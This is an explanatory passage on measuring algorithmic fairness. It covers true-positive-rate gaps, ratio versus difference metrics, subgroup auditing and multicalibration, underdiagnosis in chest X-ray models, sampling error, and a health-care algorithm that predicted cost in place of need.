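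The correlation between the gaps and the share of women in each occupation has a different weakness, which is that it ignores how large the gaps are. If every gap shrank to a tenth of its size, the correlation wouldn't change. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) therefore also reports the sum of the gaps' absolute values.

The term "TPR gap" doesn't always refer to the same calculation. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) defines it as twice the standard deviation of the groups' TPRs. With two groups, this equals the difference between their TPRs. With the three TPRs in the earlier hiring example (81%, 74% and 64%), it gives 14 points, whereas the difference between the highest and lowest is 17.

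*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported the overall gap between men and women and the RMS gap across occupations for two Llama models. The table shows the original models and two attempts to make them less biased. One changes the prompt, and the other, Lin and colleagues' own method, fixes the values of the neurons that contribute most to biased answers.

| Model | Overall gap | RMS gap | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men |
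|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, original | 6.1 | 28.5 | 76.4% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.1, neurons fixed | 1.4 | 6.5 | 70.6% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.2, original | 4.5 | 25.6 | 74.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.2, prompt changed | 1.2 | 29.1 | 56.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama-3.2, neurons fixed | 1.0 | 10.5 | 79.4% | 70.0% |

In Llama-3.2, the changed prompt nearly closed the overall gap, but the overall gap doesn't show that the gaps within occupations grew slightly and that the model became much less accurate for everybody. Fixing neurons worked better. It improved accuracy for both women and men in Llama-3.2, but in Llama-3.1 the gap narrowed partly because accuracy for women fell by almost 6 points.

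### Differences and ratios

A gap is the difference between two rates, and their ratio can give a very different impression. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, give the example of false-positive rates of 2% and 1%. The rates differ by only one percentage point, but people in the first group are twice as likely to suffer the error.

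To compare the two approaches, Yeh and colleagues define a ratio-based measure that is zero when the rates are equal:

1 − smaller rate / larger rate = difference / larger rate

One minus the ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5 for rates of 2% and 1%, while the difference is 0.01. Since no rate can exceed 1, this ratio-based measure is never smaller than the difference. A developer who keeps it below 0.1 also keeps the difference below 0.1, but the reverse doesn't hold. The two measures disagree most when the rates are close to zero. Yeh and colleagues generally prefer ratios and advise researchers who use differences to report ratios too. They asked five research teams why they had used differences in earlier papers, and all five said they were following previous work.

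The difference between two groups is the same size whether we use true-positive or false-negative rates, but the ratio changes, so anyone who reports a ratio has to say which rate it uses. For example, TPRs of 99% and 98% are almost equal as a ratio, but the corresponding false-negative rates are 1% and 2%, so one group's members are twice as likely to be missed.

The compounding effect depends on the ratio of the TPRs. A gap of 20 points would reduce women's share of surgeons from 14.6% to 11.7% if the TPRs were 70% for women and 90% for men, but to 5.4% if they were 10% and 30%.

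### Wrong assignments and precision

If a classifier labels a female surgeon a nurse, the error lowers women's TPR for surgeons and raises their false-positive rate for nurses. The TPR gap reflects only the first effect. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) defines a matching false-positive rate gap for each occupation, which would show whether the classifier mislabels women as nurses more often than it does men.

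These differences look small because most people aren't in any given occupation, but they can greatly affect the positive predictive value, or precision. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 women and 10 of 1,000 men are nurses. The classifier's TPR is 90% for women and 80% for men, and its false-positive rates are 2% and 1%. The second row changes only the number of nurses.

| Nurses in the test data | Precision, women | Precision, men |
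|---|---|---|
| 100 women and 10 men | 83% | 45% |
| 50 women and 50 men | 70% | 81% |

The precision gap changes direction even though the error rates stay the same, because precision also depends on the base rate. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) found this in the real data when they tested one classifier on the original biographies and on versions with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The correlation between the TPR gap and the share of women fell only from 0.78 to 0.75. The correlation for the precision gap went from 0.71 to −0.80 when they balanced the data by repeating biographies, and to −0.89 when they balanced it by removing some.

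They recommend balanced test data for measuring bias in a model, which makes sense for finding out what the model has learned. But a recruiter who wants to know how often the people it labels as nurses are nurses needs the precision in the population the tool will search, where the numbers of men and women may be very unequal.

Removing gender words can also improve one measure while worsening another. In *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?*, Jourdan, Loubes and colleagues (2023) trained 200 classifiers on samples of the biographies. They replaced every first name with "Camille" and gave everybody the same pronouns. The classifiers then predicted "surgeon" for more women, so the TPR gap against women shrank, but the precision gap against them grew.

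Their results for physicians were also unexpected. About half of the physicians were women, and the original classifiers favoured women on TPR, selection rate and precision. Replacing the gender words increased women's advantage on TPR and reduced it on precision. In the smallest samples, some TPR gaps had the opposite sign from the others, which illustrates that sampling error can be large.

A TPR gap also does not show whether the classifier's scores are calibrated within groups. The measure covers only two genders, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out people who don't fit that division. An and colleagues included names common among both men and women, but a name's popularity does not indicate how its owner identifies. A gap between all women and all men can also hide a larger one between, for example, Black women and white men.

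### Newer language models

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, studied what happens to the gap when a language model is repeatedly trained on its own writing. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 real biographies. The model then wrote new biographies by continuing the openings of real ones, and they trained it on those and repeated the process. They tested it by asking it to choose between a person's occupation and a related one, such as nurse and physician, so guessing would be right half the time. Their gap score is based on the average of the squared gaps.

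| Rounds on its own writing | Gap score | Occupation accuracy | General knowledge (MMLU test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 81.9% | 33.8% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% |

The gap grew in the first round, before the model had lost much general knowledge. It grew in line with existing stereotypes, moving further in women's favour for nurses and further in men's favour for professors. Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias can increase before the usual warning signs appear. The first round supports this, but by the time the gap peaked, the model's general knowledge had clearly declined too. They also point out that the model kept getting better at predicting text, but this is weaker evidence because they measured it on each round's training text, most of which the model had generated.

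In another version, the model wrote biographies from scratch after seeing three examples. The gap score rose to 18.8 after two rounds and was back to 13.5 after five. The later drop wasn't a recovery, since a gap can also shrink when a model gets worse for everybody. By the fifth round, occupation accuracy had dropped to 71.7% and general knowledge accuracy to 24.6%, about what guessing would give on a four-choice test.

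*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) tested 16 open language models on classifying 30,000 of the biographies into the 28 occupations. It measured how far the mix of predicted occupations differed between women and men, which is a version of demographic parity. SmolLM2-1.7B classified 28.7% of the biographies correctly and had a gap of 13.3%, while Qwen2.5-0.5B classified 47.1% correctly and had a gap of 28.3%. These gaps aren't comparable with TPR gaps, because demographic parity ignores people's actual occupations. A model that always predicted "professor" would be right for 30% of these biographies and have no gap on either measure.

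A TPR gap can't measure bias in tasks that have no right answer, such as writing a story. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked versions of the open model OLMo 3 to write stories about workers whose gender the prompts didn't state. After the first stage of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were 2.31 times those of the raw model, rising to 2.77 times after the second stage and 3.14 times after the third. The differences between stereotypically male and female occupations remained.

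A model can also associate gender with ability without showing a visible gap. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) found that a user's gender, race and social class affected several models' internal representations of the user's expertise, even where the models' answers showed no disparity. Changing those representations directly changed the answers, including in a hiring task.

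### Biographies and hiring decisions

Orgad and Belinkov illustrate the harm of a TPR gap with a hypothetical CV-filtering tool that would pass over qualified women more often than qualified men. In the biography data, though, a true positive is someone who already has the job title, which isn't the same as being a good candidate for a vacancy. A hiring tool may also receive the job title directly and so have no need to predict it.

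Tests in which language models judge applicants have produced less consistent results than tests on the biographies. *FAIRE* (2025) had several models rank résumés with male and female names. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave men an average rank of 1.37 and women 1.63 (lower is better), while Llama 3.3 70B gave men 1.62 and women 1.38. Neither result shows how those models would classify the biographies, and a small gap on the biographies would be weak evidence that a model treats applicants equally.

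## Auditing overlapping subgroups

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview. The applicants who could do the job include 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women. A positive prediction leads to an interview, and the true-positive rates are:

| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Women | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Both sexes | 70% | 70% | 70% |

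A qualified Black woman is 40 percentage points less likely to get an interview than a qualified white woman or Black man, yet an auditor who compares TPRs by race alone or by sex alone finds no gap. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) called this problem "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In their more extreme example, a classifier accepts every Black man and white woman and rejects everyone else.

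If the four subgroups are the same size, the race and sex gaps can both be zero only if white men have the same TPR as Black women, and white women have the same TPR as Black men. An exact match is unlikely. More often, disadvantages probably add up. If the TPRs were 90% for white men, 80% for white women and Black men, and 70% for Black women, the gap would be 10 points by race and 10 points by sex, but 20 points between white men and Black women.

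As attributes are added, there are soon too many combinations to check them all. Ten attributes with two values each divide a population into 1,024 cells. If subgroups can also be defined by only some of the attributes, there are 59,048 subgroups, and many of them will contain hardly anyone.

### Missed disease in chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found disadvantages that added up in this way. They trained the same type of neural network on each of three public datasets and on all three combined.

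| Dataset | Hospital | Images | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | 65,079 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 223,648 | 64,740 |
| ChestX-ray14 | National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 30,805 |

The disease labels came from software that processed the radiologists' reports. An image with none of the listed diseases has the label "no finding". A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to see first would give lower priority to patients with a "no finding" prediction, so the most harmful mistake is to call a sick patient healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues coded "no finding" as 1, which makes this mistake a false positive. If we code disease as 1 instead, the same mistake is a false negative, and a gap in the rate of missed disease is a TPR gap.

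Only MIMIC-CXR included data on race and insurance. With one threshold for everybody, the models trained on it missed disease more often in women, in Black and Hispanic patients, in patients under 20, and in patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. Miss rates tended to be higher still for patients in two of these groups. They were higher in Hispanic women than in white women, and highest in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. The smallest subgroups didn't consistently have the highest miss rates, so a shortage of training images probably doesn't fully explain the differences.

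Results by age and sex were similar for CheXpert and the combined data, but in ChestX-ray14 the models missed disease most often in men and in patients over 80. The hospital that supplied the ChestX-ray14 images admits only people with illnesses its researchers are studying, and about 1% of the images in the dataset come from people over 80.

The groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that random noise would have increased both errors, so the models must be biased towards predicting "healthy" for these groups in particular. The share of "no finding" predictions that were wrong followed a different pattern, and was lower for women than for men and for younger patients than for older ones. Young people are less often ill, so a "no finding" prediction can be more reliable for them even though the model misses more of their disease. The COMPAS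 data showed the same conflict between predictive values and error rates.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, dispute that these results reveal bias in the models. They would expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates even if the same image features indicate disease in every group, because the groups differ in age and in how common disease is. In CheXpert, the label "no finding" applied to 7% of white women over 40 and 15% of those under 40, compared with 9% and 21% of Black women in the same age groups. A developer can reduce gaps of this kind by reweighting the training data or adjusting the thresholds.

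Wrong labels are much harder to fix. If doctors have overlooked disease in Black women, the records list some sick Black women as healthy, and a model can learn to make the same mistake. The test images came from the same records as the training images, so these mistakes would match the labels and count as correct. A better model that detected the disease would appear to raise false alarms, so the biased model could have the smaller measured gap. The software that produced the labels also made errors. On CheXpert's "no finding" label, its F1 score (which combines TPR and precision and has a maximum of 1) was only 0.76 against radiologists' annotations.

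Bernhardt and colleagues don't claim that the models are fair. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that unequal rates of missed disease matter even when disease is more common in some groups than in others. This seems right for a hospital deciding whether to use a model, because belonging to a healthier group doesn't help a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. Bernhardt and colleagues' objection matters more to the developer, who can't choose a remedy without knowing what causes the unequal rates.

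### Newer imaging models

More capable models have similar gaps. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays and their written reports without disease labels. On 666 CheXpert images, it detected three conditions about as well as three radiologists, or better. But its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than the radiologists' rates did, especially between Black women and white men.

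That comparison includes very few Black women. About 5% of all CheXpert images are of Black patients, so a test set with the same mix would have about 36 images of Black patients, including about 15 of Black women. The much larger MIMIC-CXR dataset gives firmer evidence about age and sex. In that dataset, CheXzero's rate of missed disease was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

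Yang and colleagues also found that CheXzero's internal representations contained information about patients' age, sex and race. The radiologists did barely better than chance at judging race from an X-ray. This information might cause the gaps, but the study doesn't establish this. Stating the patient's group in the prompt narrowed some gaps, such as those for lung opacity, but not those for pneumonia.

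*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether gaps arise because a model ranks some groups' images less well or because all groups share one threshold. The study tested 117 models, each designed to detect one of 13 findings. A positive prediction means the model reports the finding, so a false positive means it reports a finding that is absent.

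They measured ranking by the AUROC, the chance that a random image with the finding scores higher than a random image without it. If every score in one group dropped by the same amount, the group's AUROC wouldn't change, but with a shared threshold the model would flag fewer of both its sick and its healthy members.

| Race differences within one hospital | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant difference in AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
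| Models with a significant difference in TPR | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant difference in FPR | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in FPR | 12 points | 6 points |

A lack of significant TPR differences isn't very reassuring, because TPRs depend only on the images with the finding, usually a minority. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the models' median TPR was 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for white patients, and the median FPRs were 13% and 28%, respectively. Both rates were lower for Hispanic patients, as we would expect if their scores were lower overall.

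Balancing the races in the data used to train the image-processing part of the models didn't remove the FPR differences, which appeared even when that part had random weights. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals examine their thresholds before retraining a model, although they didn't test whether new thresholds would help. They also caution that they haven't shown the AUROCs to be equal. In MIMIC-CXR the median difference between races was 0.060, and a typical test could only detect differences of about 0.082 or more.

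Their results also show how easily one attribute can stand in for another. When they compared patients within each hospital, 116 of the 117 models had a significant difference in FPR by type of insurance, but only 18 did when they also compared patients within the same age band. Medicaid patients are much younger on average than patients with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left Medicare out of their comparison for this reason, but some of the Medicaid gap they found may still be an age gap.

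Differences between hospitals can also look like differences between races. In a study by Lotfinia and colleagues, all the Hispanic test patients came from one hospital. When the researchers pooled the data from both hospitals, 40 models had a significant race difference in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that a neural network could identify which dataset an X-ray came from with almost perfect accuracy, so a model may learn to recognize a hospital's equipment instead of signs of disease.

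Lotfinia and colleagues compared races within age bands but didn't combine race with sex, so we can't tell from their study whether thresholds also explain the results for groups such as Hispanic women.

### Searching for the worst subgroup

These studies chose their subgroups in advance. Kearns and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covered far more subgroups than anyone could list. The guarantee can't cover every possible subgroup, because the people a classifier gets wrong are also a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%.

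They therefore define each subgroup by a simple rule that uses only protected attributes. The rule might join attributes with "and", as in "Black and female and under 30". Or it might give each attribute a weight and include everyone whose total is above a cutoff, which allows infinitely many subgroups. Because the rules are simple, a large enough sample gives reliable estimates for all the subgroups at once.

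A classifier passes if, for every subgroup g,

P(g, Y = 0) × |FPR of g − overall FPR| ≤ γ

The first factor is the share of the whole population that belongs to the subgroup and has a negative outcome, and γ is the largest violation allowed. A matching definition for false-negative rates limits TPR gaps.

In the interview example, suppose half of all applicants are qualified. The 100 qualified Black women are then 12.5% of all applicants, and their TPR is 20 points below the overall 70%. The violation is 0.125 × 0.20 = 0.025, so an auditor would detect it only if γ were below 0.025.

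Finding the worst subgroup among a huge number is much harder than checking a single one. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is essentially as hard as a standard problem in machine learning. The auditor looks only at people with a negative outcome and tries to predict the classifier's decisions from their protected attributes alone. If a simple rule does this better than always guessing the more common decision, either the people it picks out or everyone else in that group must have an unusual false-positive rate.

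In the example where the classifier accepts only Black men and white women, neither race nor sex alone predicts its decisions better than a coin toss. But the rule "everyone except Black women gets accepted" is right 75% of the time, which shows that Black women fare unusually badly.

Under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve this learning problem in every case, even for simple rules, so the same is true of auditing. Common methods such as logistic regression still often work well on real data, and an auditor can use them to search for subgroups. Any large gap the search finds is easy to confirm, but one may still exist even if the search finds nothing.

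To train a classifier that passes the audit, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two programs. In each round, the Learner chooses the classifier with the lowest total of errors and fairness penalties imposed so far. The Auditor then looks for the subgroup with the largest violation and, if that violation exceeds γ, adds a penalty for it. After many rounds, the system keeps all the Learner's classifiers and picks one at random for each decision, so fairness depends partly on chance, as it does in Hardt and colleagues' correction.

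If both programs can solve their learning problems, one version of the game provably gets close to the most accurate system that passes the audit, within a reasonable number of steps. The experiments used a simpler version with a weaker guarantee. The task was to predict which of 1,994 American communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The subgroups depended on 18 attributes related to race, such as the racial makeup of a community and of its police force.

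After several thousand rounds, most versions of the model had more or less settled. The most accurate version had an error rate of about 12% and a violation of 0.025, while a version with no violation had an error rate of about 21%. Predicting low crime everywhere would be wrong 30% of the time, so removing the whole violation halved the model's advantage over that guess. Many versions fell in between, with smaller violations than the most accurate version and lower error rates than the one with no violation. Kearns and colleagues measured these results on the training data, so they might be worse for new communities.

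Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018), tested the method on four datasets and found large gains in fairness with a mild loss of accuracy. Classifiers trained to be fair only on each attribute separately still treated some subgroups quite unfairly, so hidden gaps like those in the interview example also occur in practice.

### What the size weighting lets through

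Kearns and colleagues multiply each difference by the size of the subgroup, which means that a small subgroup can have a very large difference. If γ is 0.01, the limits are:

| Share of the population in the subgroup with a negative outcome | Largest difference in FPR allowed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 points |
| 20% | 5 points |
| 5% | 20 points |
| 2% | 50 points |
| 1% | 100 points |

Suppose a city of a million people uses the classifier to choose whom to investigate for fraud. The classifier could flag all 10,000 innocent members of a minority and still pass the audit.

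The weighting exists because error rates in small groups are uncertain. That uncertainty is a limitation of the data and doesn't weaken a small group's complaint. The weighting is also more lenient than the uncertainty requires. Halving a group's size increases the margin of error by about 40% but doubles the difference allowed. In a group with 10,000 innocent people, the margin of error is at most about one percentage point, so chance couldn't explain an error rate of 100%.

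The definition also compares each subgroup with the overall rate, not with other subgroups. In the interview example, each cell is 20 points from the overall TPR, but the gap between cells is 40 points. An auditor should therefore report the largest gaps between subgroups as well as the weighted violation.

### Calibration in every subgroup

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to scores. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection, including ones that overlap, such as Black women and women under 30.

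A developer can build such a score by repeatedly correcting an existing one. Suppose 100 people in each of the four groups apply for a loan, repayment is the positive outcome, and a crude model gives everyone a score of 0.5.

| | Share who repay | Original score | Score after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 70% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Black women | 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| White men | 30% | 0.5 | 0.3 |
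| White women | 70% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The original score is calibrated by race and by sex, because half of each race and half of each sex repay. The developer searches the collection for a subgroup whose repayment rate doesn't match its score, finds Black women, and lowers their score to 0.3. The only women left with a score of 0.5 are now white, and 70% of them repay, so the score is no longer calibrated for women as a whole. The developer then raises white women's score to 0.7. Similar patches for Black men and white men remove the remaining violations.

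This process has to end because every patch makes the score more accurate. Moving a set of people to the right average reduces the mean squared error by

share of the population × (change in score)²

The first patch corrects an error of 0.2 for 25% of the population, which reduces the mean squared error by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. The mean squared error always lies between 0 and 1, so if each patch corrects an error of at least 0.05 for at least 1% of the population, there can be at most 1/(0.01 × 0.05²) = 40,000 patches. Without a minimum group size, this limit would not hold, and the smallest groups would have too little data to patch reliably.

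Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated score exists for any collection of large subgroups and needn't be much more complicated than the rules that define the subgroups. Finding the next violation still requires searching through many subgroups, so it can be as hard as the Auditor's task.

Multicalibration doesn't equalize true-positive rates. If the lender approves everyone with a patched score above 0.5, every Black man and every white woman gets a loan, and nobody else does. The TPR is 100% in those two groups and 0% in the other two, although the score is perfectly calibrated in all four. The original score treated everybody the same, so patching created the gap. Calibration conflicts with equal error rates when subgroups have different base rates, as it does for the two races in the COMPAS data.

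The patched score gives the same 0.3 to the 30 Black women who would repay and the 70 who wouldn't, because the lender knows too little to tell them apart. More information about each applicant could separate them and reduce the gap, but calibrating the score for more groups wouldn't necessarily do so.

Checking calibration in subgroups could still help explain a TPR gap like those in the X-ray studies. If a score of 0.3 means the same risk of disease in young Hispanic patients as in young white patients, the gap comes from how risk is distributed in the two groups. If it means a higher risk in the Hispanic patients, the model is underestimating their risk, and correcting their scores would find more of their disease. This check would also rely on recorded diagnoses, so it wouldn't reveal disease that doctors had missed.

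### Sampling error

A subgroup of 200 people with a base rate of 10% has only 20 members with a positive outcome. If the model finds 14 of them, its TPR is 70%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.20

The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. To reduce the margin of error to 5 points, the auditor would need about 320 positives, or a subgroup of about 3,200 people. The margin is larger for the difference between two subgroups. It is about 28 points with 20 positives in each, so an auditor could easily miss a real gap of 20 points.

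Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues left out subgroups with 15 or fewer members, but an error rate based on 16 people can still have a margin of error of about 25 points. In a Spanish dataset, Yang and colleagues found a 100-point gap in detecting tracheostomy tubes between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Only 163 images across all ages showed a tube, so at least one of the two age groups may have been very small.

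Small subgroups also produce false gaps, especially when an auditor looks for the largest one. If ten subgroups each have 20 positives and a true TPR of 70%, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about 30 points on average by chance alone. If an auditor tests 100 subgroups that the model treats equally, using the usual 5% significance level, about five will seem to have a gap.

Counting the same people more than once makes an audit much more likely to mistake chance differences between groups for real ones. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded races among patients, so that any differences between the groups were due to chance. A test that treated every X-ray as a separate person found a statistically significant difference in false-positive rate 52% of the time. When they instead resampled whole patients with all their X-rays, this happened 5% of the time, as it should.

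*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. Its measure, the "significant excess", is the distance between zero and the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. A gap of 20 points with a margin of error of 5 points has an excess of 15 points. If the margin is 28 points, the interval includes zero and the excess is zero.

The same paper introduces a training method, SAFER, that mainly penalizes gaps above such a threshold. One test used income data on 4,522 people in 228 subgroups, averaging 20 members and five positives each. The table compares SAFER with an ordinary penalty on all gaps. It gives each method's lowest log loss (a measure of how inaccurate the predicted probabilities are) among versions that at least halved the average significant excess in TPRs.

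| Data | SAFER | Ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |

The benefit is clear for the income data and very small for German credit, where almost no gaps were significant. But the threshold still matters for the German data, because without it a strong fairness penalty raised the log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model gets by giving everyone a 50% chance. The penalty removed nearly all of the model's ability to predict credit risk in order to close gaps that were mostly noise.

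SAFER also does almost nothing about a real gap in a small subgroup if the gap isn't statistically significant. The reported measure is an average over all subgroups, so an excess of 50 points in one of 228 subgroups would add only about 0.2 points to it. An auditor who used this measure would need to list the worst subgroups separately.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making such a list. The method compares each subgroup with a target, such as the population average, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. It then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups it flags. It takes far less computing time than methods that repeatedly resample the data.

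An audit of the COMPAS data found that Black men under 25 had a significantly higher rate of positive predictions than the population as a whole, and white women had a lower one. These are differences in selection rates, so they don't show whether the score made more mistakes about either group. The audit's method can also compare error rates.

Tang and colleagues use the same approach to certify models as fair, but it is less convincing for this purpose. A model is certified if the test finds no significant disparity. Disparities are harder to detect with a small test set, so a developer could improve its chances of certification by collecting less test data.

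Lotfinia and colleagues recommend that future studies test for equivalence instead. The auditor decides in advance how large a gap is acceptable, and the model passes only if the data rule out a larger one. If the limit is 10 points and both subgroups have a TPR of about 70%, each subgroup needs about 160 positives for the model to pass, even if the measured gap is zero. At a base rate of 10%, that means about 1,600 people in each subgroup.

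## A hospital care programme that predicted the wrong outcome

More data can reduce sampling error, but it doesn't help if the recorded outcome is the wrong one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found this problem in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for an extra care programme. The programme offered patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and more appointments, so patients benefited from a positive prediction. The algorithm was supposed to find the patients who needed the most help, but it predicted how much their care would cost.

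The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

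Obermeyer and colleagues measured the effect on selection by simulating replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Calibrated for cost but not for health

An auditor who checked the score against the outcome it predicted would have found little wrong.

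| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was about equally accurate at predicting cost in both groups, but Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poverty, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors can still reduce how much care people get. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though the algorithm didn't use race.

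Comparing selection rates would have been misleading too. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cutoff, so the selection rate was about 4.5% for Black patients and 2.8% for white patients. Enforcing demographic parity would have taken places away from Black patients, although they were sicker on average.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

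| Outcome predicted | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share, and the model still identified many of the expensive patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that a closer measure of need would have raised the share to 46.5%. This overstates what a new model could do, because the simulation behind that figure used patients' actual illnesses in the year the score was meant to predict. Even so, they are right to recommend that an audit name the proxies a system uses and explain why those proxies represent its goal.

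Doctors corrected only a little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen the patients with the most predicted illness at each score.

The manufacturer confirmed the findings in its data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced that excess by 84%, to 7,758.

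### Why the TPR gap inherits the fault

As with overlooked disease in the X-ray data, a model can miss people whose need was never recorded without lowering its measured TPR.

Suppose two groups each have 100 people who need care and 900 who don't. The data record all 100 people who need care in group A but only 50 in group B. The model selects 80% of the recorded cases, 20% of the unrecorded ones, and 90 of the 900 people in each group who don't need care.

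| | Group A | Group B, as recorded | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who need care | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Number the model finds | 80 | 40 | 50 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| FPR | 10% | 10.5% | 10% |
| PPV | 47% | 29% | 36% |
| Selection rate | 17% | 14% | 14% |

On the recorded data, the model has no TPR gap and nearly satisfies equalized odds. But it misses half of the people in group B who actually need care and a fifth of those in group A. Of the people whose need was not recorded, the 40 it misses count as true negatives and the 10 it finds count as false positives.

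If the records miss some positives but contain no false ones, then

true TPR = share recorded × TPR among recorded cases + share unrecorded × TPR among unrecorded cases

For group B this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The measured TPR is correct only if the model finds unrecorded cases as often as recorded ones. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) shows that this holds when the unrecorded cases are a random selection of the group's true positives.

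Random errors can still distort the other measures. If the model also found 80% of the unrecorded cases, it would treat the two groups identically. But the auditor would measure an FPR of 13.7% in group B instead of 10%, and a PPV of 24% instead of 47%. The auditor would correctly find no gap in TPR, but would also find gaps in FPR and PPV that don't exist.

Errors in the hospital's data were probably not random in this way. The algorithm relied on insurance claims, so someone who got little care would have a low recorded cost and few records for the model to learn from.

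### Which measures are more robust

Wrong labels can't change the measured selection rates of a finished model, because selection rates don't use the recorded outcome. For this reason, *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses demographic parity when several people have labelled the same cases and nobody knows the right answers. But a model that learned from wrong labels may still select the wrong people, and the hospital's selection rates show how a measurement that label errors can't affect can still lead to the wrong conclusion.

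Fawkes and colleagues compared the measures on 14 common fairness datasets. They calculated how large the true gap could be if a given share of the labels were wrong, or if the data had other faults, such as leaving out part of the population. Demographic parity was the most robust. The gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates came next, followed by equalized odds, which is more fragile because it takes the larger of those two gaps. Predictive parity was the least robust.

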